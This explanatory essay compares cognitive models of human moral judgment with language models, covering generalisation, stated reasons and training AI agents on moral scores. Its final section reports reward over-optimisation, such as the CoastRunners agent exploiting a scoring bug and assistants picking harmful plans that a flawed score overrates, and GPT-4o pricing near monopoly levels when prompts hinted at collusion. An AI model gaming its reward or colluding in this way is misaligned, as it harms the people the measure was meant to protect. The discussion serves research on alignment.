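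A cognitive model also needs information about a new population. In the Moral Machine follow-up, for instance, the original weights would have predicted the wrong majority in a choice between a criminal and a dog. The advantage of a structured model is that new weights require relatively little data. In the earlier invented example with ten yes-or-no features, reducing the typical sampling error to 5 percentage points takes

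$$n = \frac{0.2 \times 11}{0.05^2} = 880$$

answers for the structured model, with its 11 numbers to estimate, and about 82,000 for the fully flexible learner. A survey in one country could easily collect the smaller number. This benefit disappears if people there reason differently, for example if they don't regard an imagined agreement as a way of deciding what is right. A pretrained language model may also need far fewer than 82,000 answers, because it does not start from nothing.

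### Letting a language model read the story

Language models are good at reading text, and cognitive models make explicit how the facts lead to a verdict. Several researchers have tried to combine these strengths, and one method is to write the theory into the prompt. Jin, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *When to Make Exceptions*, studied cases in which people might accept breaking a rule. Language models without guidance often failed to apply rules flexibly in new situations. A model predicted people's verdicts better when the researchers first had it answer questions based on a cognitive theory, such as what the rule is for and who would be better or worse off if someone broke it. Levine and colleagues later took the same approach when they tested instructions to simulate a negotiation on easy and hard contractualist cases.

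Theory-guided prompting leaves the final judgment to the language model, which may answer without relying on the steps it has written. In *Neuro-Symbolic Models of Human Moral Judgment* (Kwon, Tenenbaum and Levine, 2024), the language model only extracts the morally relevant features from a story, and a cognitive model calculates the prediction from them. An earlier workshop version of the paper describes the resulting predictors as competitive and contrasts them with black-box systems that nobody can interpret. If the prediction is wrong, a researcher can check whether the language model misread the story or the cognitive model mishandled the features.

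This method supplies the cognitive model's inputs, but the chance of a misreading grows with the number of features. Suppose a language model codes each feature correctly 95% of the time, and its mistakes are independent. It would code three features all correctly 86% of the time (0.95³), and ten features 60% of the time. Not every mistake changes the verdict, but a cognitive model that needs a detailed description of a case is more exposed to misreading than one that needs a few facts. On Schröder's rewordings, if the language model coded the rightfully convicted prisoners as innocent, the method would produce the wrong answer however good the cognitive model was.

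Other projects use a small set of features in a similar way. *MoCa* draws on psychological research about causal and moral judgment for factors such as whether someone broke a norm and whether they knew what their action might cause. *Making AI More Trustworthy and Morally Aligned by Integrating Human Cognition* proposes "cognitive bottlenecks", which make a language model base its decision on a few psychological features. A bottleneck keeps out irrelevant details of wording, but also any important fact that its designers did not anticipate. The patient who once donated a kidney would get no credit for it, even if the language model had interpreted the story correctly.

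*Morality is Contextual* compares a structured system of this kind with language models that judge directly. Each language model was asked to choose one of three verdicts on variants of six actions, using five different prompts. The models' average agreement with people was generally between 44% and 46%, compared with 33% for random guessing. Llama 8B often failed to return any of the three permitted answers, while Qwen 80B was much more stable. The paper concludes that a structured system significantly improves both accuracy and consistency. But that system learned its contexts from human judgments, while the language models only received prompts, so the improvement could come from the extra data as well as from the structure. A fair comparison would fine-tune the language models on the same judgments.

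### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have tested a cognitive model of moral judgment against a reward model trained on labelled preferences under the same shift in features, wording or population, so the claim that cognitive models generalise better to such moral cases is a hypothesis. The Moral Machine study comes closest for new combinations. It fitted choice models and a neural network to the same choices, and they performed equally well.

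A direct comparison exists outside morality. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) tested Centaur on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not in its fine-tuning data. Participants must work out an unstated rule for sorting cards, such as by colour or shape, and adapt when it changes. A cognitive model designed for this test predicted people's choices better than Centaur did. When Centaur performed the test on its own, it made far more errors than people, both by sticking to an old rule and by abandoning a correct one. The comparison favours the cognitive model, however, because psychologists built it for this task, which was unfamiliar only to Centaur.

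A fair moral version would fit both models to the same answers and then test both on the same new cases. Researchers could collect judgments about dilemmas in which harm is a side effect, then test both models on dilemmas in which it is a means. To test changes in wording, they could use Schröder's 30 pairs, which already have human ratings. But no existing cognitive model can take all of the pairs as input. The intention model would need causal diagrams for the cases about the beard, the prisoners and the kitten, and the universalization model would need the number of people who want to trap rats.

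## Do the models capture reasons or only answers?

A model can predict people's verdicts, even on new cases, without process fidelity, which means matching the steps people use. Both differ from representing people's reasons, here meaning the considerations people would offer to justify a verdict and would accept from someone else.

A model can predict people's moral choices and describe how they make them without capturing reasons they would accept. Suppose people slightly favour whichever kidney patient appears on the left of the screen. Adding a term for screen position would make a model predict their choices better and describe more accurately how they choose, but nobody would accept "she was on the left" as a reason for giving her the kidney. Conversely, a hospital committee could write a justification that all its members accept, even though most of them had decided before hearing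 it.

### Why answers don't reveal the rule

Most of the people Keswani and colleagues interviewed about kidney allocation thought waiting time was important, but they disagreed about why. Some took a long wait as a sign of medical need, or of years spent suffering on dialysis. Others thought it was fair that whoever had waited longest should come first.

Two simple rules can represent these views. The dialysis rule gives the kidney to the patient who has been on dialysis longer. The queue rule gives it to the patient who joined the waiting list first. In these invented cases, patients can join the list before they need dialysis:

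| Case | Patient A | Patient B | Dialysis rule | Queue rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 years on list, 6 on dialysis | 2 years on list, 2 on dialysis | A | A |
| 2 | 1 year on list, 1 on dialysis | 4 years on list, 4 on dialysis | B | B |
| 3 | 7 years on list, 5 on dialysis | 3 years on list, 2 on dialysis | A | A |
| 4 | 6 years on list, 1 on dialysis | 3 years on list, 3 on dialysis | B | A |

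If a survey contains only cases like the first three, no number of answers can show which rule a person follows. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{dialysis} \mid \text{answers})}{P(\text{queue} \mid \text{answers})} = \frac{P(\text{dialysis})}{P(\text{queue})} \times \frac{P(\text{answers} \mid \text{dialysis})}{P(\text{answers} \mid \text{queue})}$$

and the last fraction is 1, because both rules predict the same answers. If people follow their rule 90% of the time, a single answer to case 4 multiplies the odds between the rules by nine (0.9/0.1). So one well-chosen question is worth more than a million of the others.

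A cognitive model does not automatically capture reasons better than a neural network. If a researcher codes both facts as "years waiting", the model will fit the first three cases perfectly but cannot represent what is different about the fourth.

### Evidence that can separate two rules

Case 4 distinguishes the rules because it separates two factors that usually occur together. The fishing experiments also did this by changing how many people wanted to use the new hook while keeping the effects of John's act the same. The main test of the intention model did not separate a means from a side effect in this way.

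Changing a single factor shows that the factor matters, but not how people use it. Response times can help, because rules that give the same answer may take different amounts of time to apply. One of Keswani's interviewees looked first at the years of life each patient would gain, and considered dependents only if those figures were close. Another awarded points for every feature. Suppose patient A would gain 15 more years than patient B, and a researcher then gives B two dependents. This brings their point totals closer, so someone who adds up points should take longer to choose A. Someone who stops at years of life should take no longer, apart from the extra reading. Boerstler's participants were slower when they gave the answer they chose less often to a hard question, which suggests that they were weighing features against each other, though people could also hesitate over which single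 feature to use.

Another test is whether a rule also predicts people's judgments in a different task. A person who follows the queue rule should also think that patients who move to another hospital ought to keep their place in line, whereas the dialysis rule gives no reason to think so. Levine and colleagues gathered this kind of evidence for virtual bargaining by asking both whether Hank should accept the stranger's offer and how much he should pay his neighbour.

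The most direct approach is to ask people for their reasons.

### What people said about kidneys

Each of Keswani's participants discussed which features ought to matter and then talked through three choices between patients. One choice used features the participant had called relevant. The other two were the same for everyone and came from the questions on which Boerstler's participants had often changed their answers. Keswani's participants were divided on both, with 14 of the 20 choosing patient A in one and 12 in the other.

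Half of the participants used cut-offs or otherwise transformed a feature before weighing it, and their reasons explained why. The interviewers had told them that people on dialysis live for 5 to 10 years on average, so some participants counted waiting time only once it reached that range. One considered whether a patient had dependents but not how many, reasoning that losing a parent causes enormous suffering whether there is one child or two.

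For example, participants penalized past drinking for two different reasons. Some used it to predict whether the patient would look after the new kidney, while others held patients responsible for having damaged the old one. A model with a single weight on drinking could fit both groups, but only the first group would be likely to drop the penalty for a patient who had completed addiction treatment.

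A standard additive model misses several patterns that participants described. Two people said child dependents mattered only if the children, or the patient, were young. Suppose someone adds 2 points for dependents when a patient is under 50 and none when the patient is older. If the survey contains equal numbers of younger and older patients, an additive model will give dependents about 1 point regardless of the patient's age, which is too low for the younger patients and too high for the older ones.

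Other participants judged a feature by how much the two patients differed. One ignored a two-year difference in waiting time because it was small. Someone who always ignored differences of two years or less would be indifferent between otherwise identical patients who had waited 1 and 3 years, and between those who had waited 3 and 5 years, but would prefer the patient who had waited 5 years to the one who had waited 1. A model that gives each patient a total score can't reproduce this pattern, because indifference requires equal scores and all three patients would therefore have to score the same. The two-stage kidney model can recover cut-offs on a feature's value, but it also scores each patient separately, so it can't reproduce the pattern either.

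Keswani and colleagues conclude that an easily understood model may not reflect how people decide. Logistic regression, for example, is easy to interpret and predicts people's choices about kidney allocation well, but it contains none of these steps.

The interviews are limited evidence of how participants made their decisions. Participants rated five descriptions of how they might have decided. Many picked the one about giving each feature a weight, but they could say only which features mattered more, not by how much. Many also confused the method they had used with the policy they would recommend. One participant said that a patient's future working hours should not matter, but then found them hard to ignore because they might indicate quality of life. Talking through the choice may have changed this person's reasoning as well as revealed it. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that participants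 may have relied on considerations they never mentioned.

### Reasons that come after the verdict

Some psychologists think people usually reach a verdict by intuition and look for reasons afterwards. In 2000 Jonathan Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy interviewed 30 students about a set of stories. In one, an adult brother and sister have sex once, in secret, using contraception, and come to no harm. Most students said this was wrong. When they mentioned birth defects or emotional damage, the interviewer pointed out that the story excluded these. Many dropped their reasons but still called it wrong, and some admitted that they couldn't explain why. The researchers called this moral dumbfounding.

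Later studies challenged this interpretation. Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman reported in 2015 that participants tended to doubt that the siblings would be unharmed. If so, they had a reason, but the interviewer refused to accept it. Matthew Stanley, Siyuan Yin and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argued in 2019 that people may object to the risk the siblings took, just as they blame a drunk driver who gets home safely. Cillian McHugh and colleagues found in 2017 that some people do admit to having no reason for their verdict, though the number depended on what counted as dumbfounding. The effect is probably real but less common than the original interviews suggested.

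Stronger evidence of after-the-fact reasoning comes from a 2012 experiment by Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg, in which a questionnaire secretly reversed two of the moral statements people had just rated. Of the 160 participants, 69% failed to notice at least one reversal, and many argued fluently for the opposite of what they had originally said. Those arguments can't have described how they reached their original answers.

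How well people can report the reasons for their moral judgments also depends on the principle involved. In 2006 Fiery Cushman, Liane Young and Marc Hauser asked people to justify giving different verdicts on pairs of similar dilemmas. People could generally explain that causing harm by acting is worse than allowing it, or that physical contact makes harm worse. They generally did not mention the difference between harm as a means and harm as a side effect, although it influenced their verdicts.

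Stated reasons are useful but imperfect evidence of how people reach their verdicts, so researchers should check them by varying one factor at a time and seeing whether the verdicts change as the reasons predict. If someone says waiting time matters because dialysis is dangerous, they should choose patient B in case 4. People may also sincerely endorse an explanation they made up afterwards. Such an explanation is good evidence of what they accept as a justification, even though it is poor evidence of what caused the verdict.

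### Does Centaur explain anything?

Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on 160 psychology experiments, has become the main test of whether accurate prediction amounts to a theory of the mind. Binz and colleagues argued that a model that predicts behaviour in any domain would be an important step towards a unified theory of cognition. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) say in *Not Even Wrong* that an early version of the Centaur paper presented the model as the first true unified model of human cognition, and that the version published in *Nature* made a weaker claim.

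Orr and colleagues praise the dataset but don't think Centaur is even a step towards such a theory. They argue that a theory of cognition has to specify the mechanisms that produce behaviour, and Centaur proposes none. They also argue that a theory has to exclude some possibilities. For example, no serious theory of memory allows people to remember long lists better than short ones, but Centaur could be trained to reproduce that pattern as readily as the real one. Centaur also doesn't specify how long any mental step takes, so response times can't be used to test it as they can for drift-diffusion models.

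They also object to the comparison with people, because Centaur and the participants were not doing quite the same task. Centaur read written descriptions of the experiments, while the original participants often saw pictures and had to respond at a certain pace. Nobody had tested people on the written versions.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* calls the underlying mistake the "ascription fallacy", which is concluding from similar behaviour that an AI system works the way people do. Its experiments used the two-step task, in which people make pairs of linked choices for rewards. Psychologists use the task to separate model-based from model-free learning. Other language models, not trained on the task but given information about its structure, fitted people's choices about as well as Centaur did, and some of the differences were not statistically significant. The similarity between Centaur's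 internal activity and human brain scans was also easy to reproduce with models that lacked Centaur's fine-tuning.

These results show that a good fit is weak evidence for a human-like mechanism, since quite different systems can achieve it, but they don't show that Centaur lacks such a mechanism. The objection also applies to cognitive models, whose stated mechanisms can be wrong even when the models fit well. The universalization equation could fit people's approval of John's hook even if nobody imagined everyone using the hook. An explicit mechanism does add predictions that could turn out to be false, such as the prediction that approval would fall at two different thresholds.

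### Do language models weigh what people weigh?

Researchers can test whether a general-purpose system captures reasons by changing one morally important factor at a time. Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, had a language model turn causal diagrams into 50 scenarios, each in eight versions. People, GPT-4 and Claude-2 all rated the act as less permissible and the harm as more intentional when the harm was a necessary means instead of a side effect.

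*MoCa* measured how strongly each factor counts. It used 62 moral stories from four psychology papers and collected 25 yes-or-no answers to each. Experts marked whether the harm was a means or a side effect, whether the agent used personal force, whether the harm was avoidable, whether the agent stood to benefit, and whether the agent acted on the victim or on the thing causing the harm. The researchers then estimated how much each factor changes approval on average. In this invented example, two judges respond in the same direction but not to the same degree:

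| Change to the story | People | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Harm becomes a means | −20 points | −5 points |
| Agent uses personal force | −10 points | −25 points |

If a story contains both changes, each judge's approval falls by 30 points, so a test using only such stories would show perfect agreement. *MoCa* estimated the effect of each factor separately and found that language models weighed the factors quite differently from people, even though newer models agreed with people more overall.

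That overall agreement was still low. The best model, GPT-4, matched people's leaning (yes, no or ambiguous) on about 42% of the moral stories. People were split on 29 of the 62, so always answering "ambiguous" would have scored 47%. GPT-4 did better when people clearly leaned one way, giving a randomly chosen "yes" story a higher score than a randomly chosen "no" story about 74% of the time. These language models date from 2023 or earlier, and newer ones might weigh the factors differently.

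Researchers can also change a neural network's processing directly, which they can rarely do with people. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) compared the internal activity of 14 models as they processed text about different kinds of moral violation, such as cruelty or disloyalty. The average difference in activity between one kind and the rest gave a direction for that concept. Adding a multiple of this direction to a model's internal activity shifted its moral answers in predictable ways. The concepts therefore help cause the answers and are not just present in the wording. This does not show whether the models combine the concepts as people do, which needs tests like *MoCa*'s.

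### Telling competence from imitation

Evaluators could also grade the reasons a language model writes out. In a 2026 *Nature* roadmap for testing the moral competence of language models, Julia Haas and colleagues distinguish moral performance, which is giving acceptable answers, from moral competence, which is giving them because of the morally relevant considerations. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) summarises their main worry as a "facsimile problem", in which a model may imitate the surface of moral reasoning without any stable underlying commitments.

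This problem is severe because the training data contain the standard dilemmas and centuries of commentary on them. UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of the roadmap's authors works, describes the proposed remedies. Testers should write cases unlike anything in the training data and repeat each one in different formats, since models have given opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple-choice or open-ended. They should also vary relevant details, such as whether a lie to one's spouse protects a surprise party, which makes it more acceptable, and irrelevant ones, such as whether the lie is told on a Tuesday.

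The roadmap also raises the problem of pluralism. Morality varies across cultures, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a language model can answer from several incompatible moral standpoints instead of a stable one. A model that gave a Kantian reason for one answer and a utilitarian reason for another might justify each acceptably without either reason guiding its answers.

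Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (*Discerning What Matters*, 2025) divide moral competence into parts that a tester can score: finding the relevant features, weighing them, linking them to moral reasons, reaching a coherent judgment, and noticing when information is missing. They argue that most earlier tests highlighted the relevant features in advance. The cognitive models usually don't have to find these features either, because researchers supply their inputs.

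*MoReBench* (2025) grades reasoning on a much larger scale. Fifty-three people with expertise in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas. Each criterion has a weight from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). A language model then checked which criteria each answer met. The researchers mainly graded the "thinking traces", the text a model generates before its final response, although for some commercial models only a summary of this text was available.

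To check that the criteria didn't just reward one verdict, experts wrote high-quality arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 of the dilemmas. The two sets averaged 0.53 and 0.55, which is not a significant difference. Grading arguments this way is a real advance on comparing verdicts. But even good human arguments fell well short of a perfect score, so language models' scores need careful interpretation. On average, the 14 models satisfied 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, 53% of those about identifying relevant considerations and 48% of those about explaining how the considerations fit together. In one dilemma about AI chess tutors, Gemini 2.5 Pro missed that relying on a tutor could weaken students' independent thinking and so hurt their results in an upcoming tournament.

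Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that these scores underestimate the models. An open-ended answer may leave out things its writer knows, so they asked the models to write grading criteria, as the experts had done. Three leading models wrote criteria that covered 84–89% of the content of the experts' criteria. Zhu and Lazar also judged that 44% of the experts' criteria were too specific by the benchmark's own standard. When they rewrote these, the average score of 13 models rose from 71 to 89.

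Zhu and Lazar's results show that the models can identify which considerations philosophers think relevant. The results are weaker evidence about whether the models use those considerations. The small model Llama 3.1 8B covered 86% of the human content when writing criteria, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but scored only 54 when analysing the dilemmas. Looser criteria are also easier for everyone to meet. Zhu and Lazar say their results don't settle whether models reach their judgments for the right reasons.

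Evidence is mixed on how much morally irrelevant details affect language models. Zhu and Lazar cite research in which unrelated emotional context shifted models' judgments by more than 30%. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) reports more encouraging results. After morally irrelevant changes to cases, eight models listed a different number of moral features, but the content of the lists stayed much the same. Competence requires more than listing the right features, because a model could do that and still base its answer on something else.

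### Which cognitive models have a claim to reasons?

The same standards apply to the cognitive models. A claim that a model captures people's reasons needs evidence that a consideration changes their verdicts when everything else is held fixed, and people must also accept that consideration as a justification.

| Model | Evidence about process | Would people accept its considerations? |
|---|---|---|
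| Universalization | Approval falls when only the number of interested people changes | Yes, "What if everyone did that?" is a familiar objection |
| Virtual bargaining | Explains suggested payments as well as verdicts, and some people describe imagining a bargain | Yes, they include consent and compensation |
| Intention and permissibility | Means and side effects get different verdicts, but the model's own steps are untested | Probably, though people seldom mention the distinction |
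| Two-stage kidney model | Its steps resemble the ones people describe, but it predicts little better than logistic regression | Yes, if the person endorses the features |
| Wartime trade-off function | Choices are consistent, with no direct evidence about the steps | Yes for the lives at stake, but not for the shape of the curve |
| Repaired Moral Machine model | None beyond its predictions | Only partly, because many of its weights mean little on their own |

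Universalization has the best claim to capturing people's reasons, because both kinds of evidence support it and its rivals predicted different results. Virtual bargaining is second, because the evidence that people imagine an agreement comes from the follow-up experiments and what participants said, not from its fitted equation. The intention model uses a distinction that affects judgments and has a long history in law and philosophy, but nobody has shown that people apply it by deleting parts of a causal diagram.

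Even the best claim that a model captures people's reasons applies to only some people. About a quarter of participants changed their verdict on the hook as more people became interested in it. An AI system that used universalization to explain everyone's verdicts would therefore attribute to most participants a reason that their answers gave no sign of.

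## What happens when an AI is trained on such a model?

The tests so far compare a model's predictions with people's answers to cases that researchers chose. In training, the AI system chooses the acts, and the model's scores determine which ones are rewarded. If the model rates a harmful act too highly, training pushes the system towards that act. A model's accuracy on typical cases is therefore a poor guide to how well it would work as a learning target.

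### When the highest score is a mistake

Suppose an AI assistant thinks of several plans, and a moral model predicts what share of people would approve of each. The model is right about 95% of plans. The other 5% are harmful plans that it scores above every acceptable one. If the assistant picks a plan at random, it picks a harmful one 5% of the time. If it picks the plan with the highest score, it picks a harmful one whenever its list of $n$ plans contains any, which has a probability of $1 - 0.95^n$:

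| Plans compared | Chance of picking a harmful plan |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 50 | 92% |
| 100 | 99% |

Although the model is equally accurate in every row, a more capable assistant does worse because it can think of more plans. Only overestimates cause this problem, because the assistant ignores plans that the model underrates. But even if half of the mistakes were underestimates, the chance with 100 plans would be 92%.

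This failure is called over-optimisation, and it happens in practice. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an AI agent trained to maximise its score didn't finish the course because it had found a bug that gave it a high score for crashing round in circles (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017, *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*).

Cognitive models have exploitable mistakes too. The intention model, for example, gives the number of lives only 20% of the weight in its score. Suppose developers set the probability of harmful intent to 0 because they believe they know their system's goals. The published formula then gives a score of about 71% to saving one person in a way that kills a thousand as a side effect. The researchers tested the formula on tracks with at most five people, where this flaw is hardly noticeable. Levine and colleagues propose simulated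 bargaining as a proxy for real agreement, but a system rewarded for simulated consent could score well by simulating people who agree too easily.

One advantage of a short formula over a large neural network is that developers can search it for absurd high-scoring acts before they train anything on it. They can also use the score as a filter instead of maximising it. Suppose the filter lets through the 40% of plans that are acceptable, plus another 5% that are harmful but overrated by the model. If the assistant then chooses among these plans for an unrelated reason, such as speed, it picks a harmful one about 11% of the time (5/45). The risk is higher if harmful plans tend to be faster.

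### Separating values from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that an AI system cannot correct its moral model just by watching people for longer. They describe a person as a reward function $R$, which represents what the person values, and a planner $p$, which turns those values into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's biases and slips. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, $\pi = p(R)$.

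Consider Maria, an invented transplant coordinator. She gives each kidney to the younger patient, except that when she is tired she picks whoever is first on the list. Several explanations fit everything she does:

| What Maria values | How she decides | What an AI serving those values would do |
|---|---|---|
| Saving younger patients | Sensibly, with slips when tired | Choose the younger patient every time |
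| Saving older patients | By acting against her own values, with slips when tired | Choose the older patient every time |
| Doing exactly what she does | Perfectly | Copy her, including the slips |
| Nothing | By fixed habit | Nothing in particular |

More observation can't distinguish the four explanations, because they all predict the same behaviour in every situation. The proof even assumes the observer already knows what the person would do in each situation.

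People usually prefer the simplest of several competing explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. The second explanation is almost as short as the first, because it only reverses the values and the planner, and the two reversals cancel out. The last two need little more than a description of Maria's behaviour, which any correct explanation must also produce. Preferring simplicity therefore can't rule out the absurd explanations and may even favour them.

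The proof depends on a "reasonable" programming language, since someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation was the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that sensible explanations are usually more complex than the absurd ones. A full account of someone's mistakes would have to include many details. For example, irrelevant numbers influence how much people will pay for goods, and this bias seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

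An observer therefore needs beliefs about what people value, or what counts as a mistake, that nobody can deduce from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. People often agree about when someone is being irrational, so they must share many of these assumptions.

A cognitive model can supply such assumptions. A model of Maria could include a term for tiredness and treat it as a source of error, so that her preference for younger patients would count as her value. But a good fit to Maria's choices would not show that the modeller was right to call tiredness an error. Treating tiredness as an error is easy to accept, but other influences are harder to classify. People became about 10 percentage points more willing to break a rule when a story described the victims' suffering vividly. A modeller could treat this effect as a bias to remove or as a proper response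 to suffering, and the data would fit both interpretations.

A system could also try to learn people's biases instead of having a modeller specify them. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) tested this with simulated people moving around simple grids. According to Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, the earlier paper concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge.

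### How accurate must the human model be?

Even a good psychological model will be slightly wrong about how people decide. Suppose someone can walk 2 steps to a reward worth 1 or 10 steps to a reward worth 5, and each step of delay cuts a reward's appeal to them by 20%. They choose the small reward, because the large one is 8 steps farther away and would have to be worth about 6 to tempt them ($1/0.8^8$). An observer who assumes that each step cuts the appeal by only 5% will mistake this impatience for a lack of interest and conclude that the large reward is worth less than about 1.5 to them ($1/0.95^8$).

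Hong and colleagues studied how such mistakes grow. They first show that, for any set of observed actions in a task with a continuous range of actions, they can construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the model assumes but whose values are very different from the ones the observer infers. Such a case is unlikely in practice, because the person's tendencies would have to differ from the model at precisely the actions the observer happened to see.

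Their second result rules out such contrived people by assuming that behaviour responds smoothly to values. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never leads them to choose vanilla. With $\theta^*$ for the values the observer would infer using the correct human model and $\tilde\theta$ for the ones inferred using the assumed model,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2\right] \le \frac{2}{c} \times \text{model error}$$

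where $c$ is a constant that comes from the smoothness assumption. The model error is the average difference (KL divergence) between the person's real choice probabilities and the assumed ones. If $c = 2$ and the model error is 0.04, the typical error in the inferred values is at most 0.2. Cutting the model error to 0.01 lowers this limit to 0.1. Under these conditions, better psychology leads to a tighter guarantee about people's values.

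Experiments in three small grid worlds and a spacecraft-landing game supported this. In the grid worlds, simulated people were short-sighted or overestimated their control over where they moved. In the game, ten real people often crashed because they did not allow properly for gravity. An observer who assumed near-perfect play misjudged where they were trying to land. The inferred landing place became more accurate as the researchers made the assumed player more like the real ones.

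These results are encouraging for efforts to improve cognitive models, but they don't solve either of the earlier problems. Hong and colleagues assume that the data and the correct human model identify a single set of values, whereas Armstrong and Mindermann's problem is how to know which human model is correct. The guarantee also covers only the distance between the inferred and true values, not the behaviour of a system that maximises the inferred ones. Hong and colleagues note that some environments can amplify small disagreements between the learned and true rewards, as in the example with 100 plans. A person's moral values are also much harder to describe than a landing place, which is a single number.

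### Text games with an artificial conscience

The first large experiments on steering agents with a learned moral score date from 2021 and 2022, when language models were much weaker. *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) used 25 text adventure games, in which a player types commands such as "open the door". Annotators spent six months marking harmful and helpful actions in more than 400,000 lines of the games' code. They rated each action's severity from 1 to 3, with theft at 2 and murder at 3. The games often reward bad behaviour. When experts played them through, 17.2% of the actions that earned points were immoral.

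The agent learned by trial and error to estimate $Q$, the points an action would eventually bring. A separate language model, trained on labelled examples from the ETHICS benchmark, scored how immoral each action was. If the score passed a threshold, the researchers subtracted 10 from $Q$, which effectively banned the action. They also tried subtracting an amount proportional to the raw score, and reducing the reward for immoral actions by 0.5. In some versions they replaced the learned score with the annotators' own labels. Immorality in this table is the total severity of the harm to others in one attempt at a game:

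| How the agent used moral information | Immorality | Game completed |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 3.13 | 3.7% |
| Learned score, subtracted directly | 2.42 | 3.1% |
| Learned score, as a penalty in the reward | 2.15 | 3.7% |
| Learned score, as a ban | 1.90 | 3.6% |
| Annotators' labels, as a penalty in the reward | 1.26 | 3.6% |
| Annotators' labels, as a ban | 0.13 | 3.5% |

The ban based on the moral model reduced immorality by 39% and barely reduced the agent's progress. A ban based on the annotators' labels reduced immorality by 96%, so most of the harm that remained under the first ban came from the model's mistakes. The model correctly answered only 63.4% of a hard set of moral questions. Banning immoral actions worked better than penalizing them in the reward, whether the agent used the model or the labels.

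Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives*, applied moral scores at an earlier stage. Their agent, GALAD, uses a small language model to suggest possible actions. They trained this model on records of other games and used Delphi, the model of crowdsourced moral judgments, to decide how much each example counted:

$$\text{weight} = 1 - P(\text{bad})$$

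An action that Delphi considered 90% likely to be bad therefore had only a tenth of the normal influence. GALAD then learned to play by choosing among the suggestions, which rarely included harmful actions. These results ignore the severity of harm, and so are not directly comparable with the earlier ones:

| Agent | Harm | Game completed |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks's agent with the learned ban | 1.48 | 3.4% |
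| GALAD | 1.26 | 3.8% |
| GALAD with an added moral penalty in the reward | 1.53 | 2.5% |
| GALAD with an added ban based on the annotators' labels | 0.45 | 3.5% |

GALAD did 15% less harm than the earlier agent, or 25% less for the same amount of progress. Adding a moral penalty to its reward made it more harmful and less successful. Ammanabrolu and colleagues think pursuing two goals at once makes training noisier. The penalty also came from a smaller moral model than the one that had filtered the examples, which may explain part of the difference.

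These results favour filters over rewards but are weak evidence about over-optimisation. The agents completed less than 4% of the games on average, so they were probably too weak to find many of the moral model's mistakes. A stronger agent might find high-scoring actions that the filter wrongly allows.

The annotators' labels are also an imperfect standard. Ammanabrolu and colleagues showed 210 labelled situations to crowd workers, who agreed on whether the action was good or bad only 67% of the time. The annotators had marked actions such as breaking into a house as bad regardless of context, while the workers saw the preceding 15 turns of the game. An agent that avoided every labelled harm would still behave in ways many people found wrong.

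*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) groups GALAD with other methods for learning social norms and notes that all of them need some way to judge the agent's behaviour. A cognitive model could do this, but neither of these experiments used one.

### Rewards written from a moral theory

Some researchers have replaced the learned moral score with a formula. According to *MoralReason* (2025), Tennant and colleagues (2024) trained language models on simple games of cooperation, using different rewards for utilitarian and deontological ethics. A utilitarian reward could be the total payoff to both players, and a deontological one could be a penalty for betraying a partner who has cooperated. The trained models also followed their moral framework in other games, but *MoralReason* argues that this isn't convincing evidence of generalisation, because the training was long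 and those games closely resembled the training games.

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, come closest to training an AI system on a formal model of moral motivation. They used *homo moralis*, an economic model of someone who cares partly about their own payoff and partly about what would happen if everyone acted the same way. In its simplest form, a player who chooses strategy $x$ against an opponent's strategy $y$ has the utility

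$$u(x,y) = (1-w)\,\text{payoff}(x,y) + w\,\text{payoff}(x,x)$$

where $w$ is the weight on morality. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a player who betrays a cooperator gets 5. Against a cooperator, cooperating is worth 3 for any $w$. With $w = 0.6$, betrayal is worth 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.6, so the player cooperates. With $w = 0.2$ it is worth 4.2, so the player betrays. The second term resembles universalization, although it does not ask how many people want to do the act.

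The researchers calculated the best strategies in games like this one and fine-tuned GPT-4o on the answers and the reasoning behind them. They trained another copy on purely self-interested strategies. Although the dataset was small and contained no human labels, the training also changed behaviour outside the games. When the copies set prices for two competing firms, the copy trained on moral strategies charged the least. The original GPT-4o came close to monopoly prices when the instructions implicitly encouraged collusion.

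In dilemmas about self-driving cars, both trained copies endorsed saving more lives. The self-interested copy became less willing to buy such a car when family members would be at risk. The moral copy treated everyone equally and did not change its answer. That is consistent, but many people would not judge the same way. The people who judged Hank's choices at the switch made an exception for his brother. An AI trained on a formal theory can therefore apply it in new situations, including those where people would judge differently. This is not a failure for Lu and colleagues, who wanted an agent with coherent preferences, but it would be for a system meant to learn human judgments.

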